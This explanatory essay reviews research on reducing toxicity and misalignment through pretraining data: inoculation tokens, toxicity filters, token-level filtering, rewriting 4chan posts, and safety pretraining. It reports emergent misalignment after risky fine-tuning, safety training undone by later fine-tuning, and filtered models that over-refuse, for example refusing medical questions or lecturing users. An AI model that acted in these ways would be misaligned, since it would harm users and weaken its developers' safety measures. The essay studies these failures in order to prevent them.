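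One method has partly succeeded against emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs misbehave only where this token appears. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. Misalignment on unrelated questions was 17%, compared with 41% for a model given the same system prompt but not trained on the documents. The result wasn't reliable at 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well. The method also requires whoever fine-tunes the model to put the token in the prompt, and someone trying to create a troll has no reason to do that.

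## Filtering or rewriting toxic text

Tice and colleagues got a better-behaved assistant by filtering out text about AI, but harmful fine-tuning undid the improvement. Developers have filtered out toxic text for much longer, and researchers have measured what models lose as a result. A newer option is to rewrite the text in the hope of removing the abuse while keeping the information.

### The case for removal

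The main argument for removal is that post-training suppresses bad behaviour without erasing it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After ordinary safety training, a model pretrained on unmodified web text refused most harmful requests. After the researchers fine-tuned it on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety, it complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, almost four times the earlier share.

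A company that publishes its models' weights can't control what other people fine-tune them on, so it would be better off with a model that had never learned the behaviour. Filtering is also done only once, whereas a steering vector or a monitor has to run whenever the model does. Gehman and colleagues found in experiments with GPT-2 that less toxic training text leads to less toxic output.

All of this assumes that the model doesn't need the toxic text for anything else.

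### What 28 models lost and gained

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the data at a time. The text came from C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, code and academic papers. The models are small and old by now, but few later studies have varied toxicity filters so systematically.

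"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" tested toxicity filters that scored each document with the Perspective API and removed those above a threshold, ranging from 0.95 (very lenient) to 0.3 (very strict). It also tested an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents instead.

They then tested the models in three ways. For toxic output, they had the models continue prompts and counted how often the Perspective API rated the result as toxic. For recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hate speech and bias, and tested it on new ones. They also measured how well the models answered questions on subjects unrelated to toxicity. These are the results for C4, as percentage changes from the unfiltered model:

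| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and lowered each of the other measures by roughly 2%, which looks like a fairly small loss. But Longpre and colleagues recommend prioritising recognition of toxic text during pretraining, because developers can suppress toxic output later in other ways. The OLMo-1B result, in which some 4chan data made a model easier to detoxify, supports this recommendation. Maini and colleagues' maths experiment gives a reason to doubt the recommendation, because it shows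 how easily later suppression can fail.

The fall in toxic output is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the same classifier, the Perspective API, filtered the training data and scored the output. A model could have learned a lot of hostility that the classifier misses and still get low toxicity scores.

The small losses in recognition are also uncertain. Longpre and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run per condition. Their unfiltered C4 model appears in two sets of results, and it scores 91.2 on one recognition test in the first set and 93.1 in the second. A difference of one or two points between two models therefore means little. The overall trend is more convincing, because recognition also fell steadily as they filtered the Pile more strictly.

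The averages don't show how much the effect of filtering varied between tests. With the strictest filter on C4, accuracy on ToxiGen only fell from 91.1% to 90.2%, but on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2% to 75.6%. The same filter on the Pile lowered DynaHate accuracy by only about three points, so the size of the loss is unclear. Still, filtering seems to harm recognition of difficult cases most, including insults that trolls word to get past moderators.

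Longpre and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may answer questions worse simply because they had less text to learn from. Their experiments with quality filters make this less likely. In those experiments, a classifier selected text resembling Wikipedia and books. Even when it had removed more than half of C4, a model trained on the rest answered questions slightly better than one trained on the unfiltered dataset.

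Quality filters also improved recognition by up to 1.8%, but they raised toxic output by 7–11%. In both corpora, the more toxic documents had higher predicted quality on average. Books seem to explain much of this, since they are well edited but contain a lot of swearing and sex. A developer therefore can't count on a quality filter to remove toxicity, although classifiers trained on other examples of good text, such as Olmo 3's, may behave differently.

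Removing whole sources from the Pile gave similar results. Leaving out the books, 7% of the data, lowered toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%, which suggests that models learn a good deal about toxicity from books. Leaving out the "social" sources, such as Hacker News and technical chat logs, changed both measures by less than half a percent. But those sources made up only about 1% of the data and are far politer than 4chan, so this result is weak evidence about imageboards.

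### The C4 blocklist and the people it removes

The original C4 used a much cruder filter, which removed every page containing any word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 without this filter to test its effect. The filter removed 21% of the data and cut toxic output by 26%. The Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.7, removed only 14% of the data and cut toxic output by almost as much, 24%.

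Filtering removes much more text from some groups than from others. Longpre and colleagues cite an audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues (2021), who found that little English from American minority communities, or from countries such as India and Nigeria, remained after filtering. Dodge and colleagues recommended against this kind of filtering. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) recommended stricter filtering because they found a lot of hate speech and sexual content in C4 even after the blocklist was applied. Both findings can be true because a word list removes harmless pages that contain a listed word and keeps hateful pages that don't.

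Toxicity classifiers look at more than single words, but they make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. The Perspective API was trained on comments from online forums and on annotators' judgments of what was rude. Gehman and colleagues noted that it overestimates the toxicity of African American English and of text that mentions minority identities.

Even a modest difference in error rates matters when most text is harmless. In an invented example, 1% of pages are toxic and a classifier catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of harmless pages in standard English and 10% of harmless pages in a minority dialect. The filter then removes about 3% of the standard pages and 11% of the dialect pages, and about 92% of the dialect pages it removes are harmless.

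Models trained or adjusted to be less toxic inherit the problem. Longpre and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, in which detoxification made models worse at predicting the language of underrepresented communities. They also cite Gururangan and colleagues (2022), who report that the scores from GPT-3's quality filter correlate with the wealth of the writer's postcode, but not with factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

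### Irony, reclaimed words and quoted abuse

Filters also struggle when the same words can be hostile or harmless depending on who is speaking and to whom.

Ironic wording is often milder than the writer's intent, as in the mock thanks in the rice thread. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) counts disrespect "veiled in humor" as toxicity and notes that filters based on keywords and simple rules often miss toxicity that depends on context.

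Reclaimed words have the opposite problem. These are insults that the people they once targeted now use among themselves with affection or pride. Suppose 1,000 posts contain such a word, 600 of them friendly and 400 hostile. If a filter removes 80% of the friendly posts, because the word appears in them often and casually, but only 50% of the hostile ones, 120 friendly and 200 hostile posts remain. The hostile share rises from 40% to 63%, which strengthens the link between the word and hostility. The same could happen with friendly swearing. An assistant with this bias might lecture a gay user for using a reclaimed word about his friends.

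Quotations are hard to filter because the abusive words are not the author's own. Court reports, histories, victims' accounts and moderators' guidelines all repeat abuse to describe or condemn it. A blocklist removes all of them. A classifier that scores whole documents may keep a long history book that contains a few slurs but remove a short post in which someone quotes an abusive message they received.

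### Filtering tokens instead of documents

An obvious remedy for filters that throw away a whole page over one bad sentence is to remove less text at a time.

Coalson and colleagues first tried removing documents based on their estimated influence on toxic output instead of their wording. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, estimated which documents most increased the likelihood of toxic completions, and retrained without those documents. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%. One cause was that the documents with high influence estimates were often full of common tokens such as "the", which are unrelated to toxicity.

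They then scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions, and selected about 2% of all tokens as toxic. Instead of deleting these tokens, they trained the model to find them unlikely:

loss = −Σ log P(xⱼ | earlier tokens), over ordinary tokens + λ Σ log P(xⱼ | earlier tokens), over toxic tokens

The first sum is the usual training objective. The second has the opposite sign, so the loss falls when the model gives a toxic token a lower probability, and λ sets the weight of this second sum. Toxicity fell by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary training. Coalson and colleagues also report that their models don't form the internal representations of toxicity that they found in models aligned after pretraining. They consider this an advantage because an attacker has less to reactivate. It could be a serious drawback for a developer who wants the model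 to recognise abuse, because probes and steering vectors depend on such a representation.

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens to remove knowledge and tested the method on medicine. They used about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be labelled medical. They used a sample labelled this way to train a classifier small enough to run on the full corpus.

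The paper compares two ways of filtering tokens. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. With *removal*, a special marker replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. After removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The models with token filtering scored close to chance on medical exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance in other subjects fell little, although biology suffered slightly.

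The model trained with removal learned to refuse medical questions so well because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. This method wouldn't work for a hostile sentence made entirely of common words like "you", "people" and "home".

Slurs might be an exception, since a filter could remove nearly every instance. But a model that refuses whenever it meets an unfamiliar insult would also refuse to help a victim who quotes one. Biological weapons should be much more like medicine, because the subject has its own technical vocabulary and a developer can usually accept a model that refuses to discuss it at all.

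Rathi and Radford suggest that their results probably extend to filtering for a model's character, but their explanation of the refusal result is a good reason to doubt this. Loss masking still has some appeal for forum text. If a developer masked only the troll's posts, the model could use them as context and learn how people respond, without being trained to write them. This is a guess, and in the medical experiment the model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Masking only the troll's posts would also require a classifier that can identify them.

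### Rewriting /pol/ as polite conversation

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to keep the useful content of /pol/ by rewriting its posts. They sampled 100,000 threads from the dataset behind GPT-4chan and took one message and one reply from each. They gave each pair to Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions to list any true facts, turn each fact into a question and answer, and rewrite the messages inoffensively. The rewrite had to keep as much detail as possible, preserve the "colloquial flavor" and add no opinions.

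Rewriting lowered mean toxicity from 0.19 to 0.13. The starting figure looks low for a board where 37% of posts score above 0.5, probably because it averages in several kinds of toxicity, such as threats, that most posts don't contain. Even 100,000 harmless conversations that Gemini invented from scratch scored 0.14, so the rewriting removed more of the toxicity than the small drop suggests. The rewritten exchanges were also much more varied than the invented ones, and overlapped in wording about as little as the original posts did.

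Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten exchanges and tested it on 5,000 of the questions. It answered 92% correctly, which was better than before fine-tuning. This is some evidence that the facts survived, but the test is a weak measure of /pol/'s value as training data. A model would already know the answers to many of the questions, such as whether California has good weather. In one exchange, a poster compares George R. R. Martin's novels to the Grand Slam menu at the restaurant chain Denny's, and the reply calls something, possibly the menu, one of the greatest cultural achievements in history. Gemini turned this exchange into a question about which restaurant has the Grand Slam menu.

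Fine-tuning also changed the model's style. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified its replies as human-written 31% of the time, up from 4% before fine-tuning. It is unclear whether people would have agreed, but the result suggests that a model can pick up some of forum users' style even from a cleaned-up version of their text.

In one published example, a poster sneers that another user must want foreigners to swarm the country and destroy its identity. Gemini removed the sarcasm and reversed the meaning, so in its version the poster says that the other user seems concerned about immigration and its effect on national identity.

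In another example, an angry poster claims that 49% of England is leftist and that no leftists voted for Brexit. The rewrite calmly states that 49% of voters in England identify as left-leaning and that none of them voted for Brexit. The claim is obviously false, but it now sounds like a briefing paper. Under the persona selection model, the rewrite could do more harm than the original, because a model trained on it learns to associate false claims about elections with sober, careful writers rather than ranting posters.

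Rewriting also takes a lot of computing power. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the worst case it could take about a third as much as a full training run on the same data, although a developer could use a smaller model for the rewriting and would have to rewrite the data only once.

### Rewriting with a toxic model as a guide

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, describe a method called HSPD that also rewrites toxic text but relies less on the rewriting model's judgment. They fine-tune a small model on hate speech and run it alongside the model that does the rewriting. At each step, they compare the two models' predictions for every possible next token, much as Kilcher proposed comparing GPT-4chan with GPT-J to detect toxic text. They lower the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most, and they lower more tokens by more when the two models disagree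 strongly. They produce several rewrites of each text and choose the one with the best balance between low toxicity t and similarity in meaning s:

score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned several older models on the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%, while the best rival methods lowered it to 42%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only one percentage point, but the output became harder for a reference model to predict and much more repetitive, with about half as many distinct word pairs.

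They present HSPD as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, but they fine-tuned each model on only 640 rewritten texts. Their results show that a little polite text can change how an existing model writes, but they did not test what a model would learn from a fully rewritten corpus. They also used the same classifier to choose the rewrites and score the final models, much as in Longpre and colleagues' filtering experiments.

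A more basic problem is that the scoring rule rewards keeping a hateful claim. Suppose λ is 0.5, as in the main experiments, and the original text is a conspiracy theory about a minority. With invented numbers, a politely worded version of the same theory might have a toxicity of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.95, for a score of 0.825. A version that drops the theory might have a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.6, for a lower score of 0.775.

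Some of the published rewrites keep the original's prejudice in milder language. One original uses a slur to claim that Jews are in charge, and the rewrite makes the same claim without the slur. Another rewrite turns a wish to stab a Muslim family into a wish to "intervene harshly" whenever the writer sees them. A toxicity filter would probably have caught both originals, but it might let the rewrites through. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and the original tone, but not that it can disguise prejudice.

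### Rewriting with an explanation

Maini and colleagues scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the moderately unsafe documents to explain why the content was sensitive or misleading. They turned the worst documents, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

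They pretrained models on different combinations of this material, gave them all ordinary safety training, and fine-tuned them on the maths problems. These are the shares of harmful requests that the models then complied with:

| Pretraining text | Complied |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
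| With ethics articles added | 20.0% |

The second row is the most direct evidence against removal alone, since the model trained only on the safest text was less safe than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think it had seen too few unsafe patterns to learn how to respond to them. The difference is only five points, though, and the filtered corpus was less varied, which could have hurt the model in other ways.

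Adding rewritten text made the model safer than either alternative. The later improvements are less surprising, because refusal dialogues directly teach the behaviour that the test measures. Safety pretraining didn't seem to make the models refuse too much, since it did not make them less helpful on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

The rewrites still lose information. One original is a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent gently explains lynching to a child. The published part of it leaves out the place, the date and the fact that people bought the postcards as souvenirs, which shows how normal the killings seemed to them.

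Jiang and colleagues tried to preserve facts and forbade any commentary, so false claims stayed in uncorrected. Shao and colleagues tried to preserve meaning, so prejudice stayed in too. Maini and colleagues added commentary, but they wanted every sentence to be safe when read alone, which rules out quoting a troll to explain him. Of the three methods, Maini and colleagues' is probably the best for an assistant's character, because the text at least comes from a speaker with good values.

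### What moderation requires

Content moderation is the clearest case in which a model needs to understand the original text. Longpre and colleagues point out that platforms increasingly depend on models to recognise toxic language, and that what counts as toxic varies with the setting. A model may have to judge three posts that contain the same insult, one from a stranger attacking someone, one from a friend teasing him, and one from the target reporting what the stranger wrote. It has to work out who is speaking, whom they are addressing and whether they mean it. It also has to recognise a board's codes, such as the triple brackets, and slurs misspelled to get past a filter.

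Rewriting removes many of these clues. Shao and colleagues found that their rewritten texts used a narrower vocabulary, which they attribute to the loss of rare toxic words and non-standard spellings. A moderator has to learn those words and spellings, but a model trained only on rewrites such as "I disagree with your assessment" would learn little about how the original /pol/ posts were worded.

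A company could leave this work to a separate model trained on the originals, such as a detector built from GPT-4chan. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning on labelled examples can restore most of the ability to recognize toxic text that a model loses through filtering, at least in easy cases. But an assistant also needs some of this understanding itself. A teenager may paste in a message from a group chat and ask whether it's a joke or a threat, and the assistant can't answer well if it has seen such messages only in polite paraphrase.

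For that purpose, it makes more sense to keep some of the original text and mark it. Maini and colleagues also tried this, inserting a special warning token at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages. When the model writes, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to lead to that token. With the warnings added to the other measures, compliance with harmful requests after the maths fine-tuning fell to about 8%. It was about 30% when they introduced the warnings only during fine-tuning, so the model apparently has to learn the connection during pretraining. They didn't test whether the model could recognise a joke or a troll, and a single warning token can't distinguish between the two.
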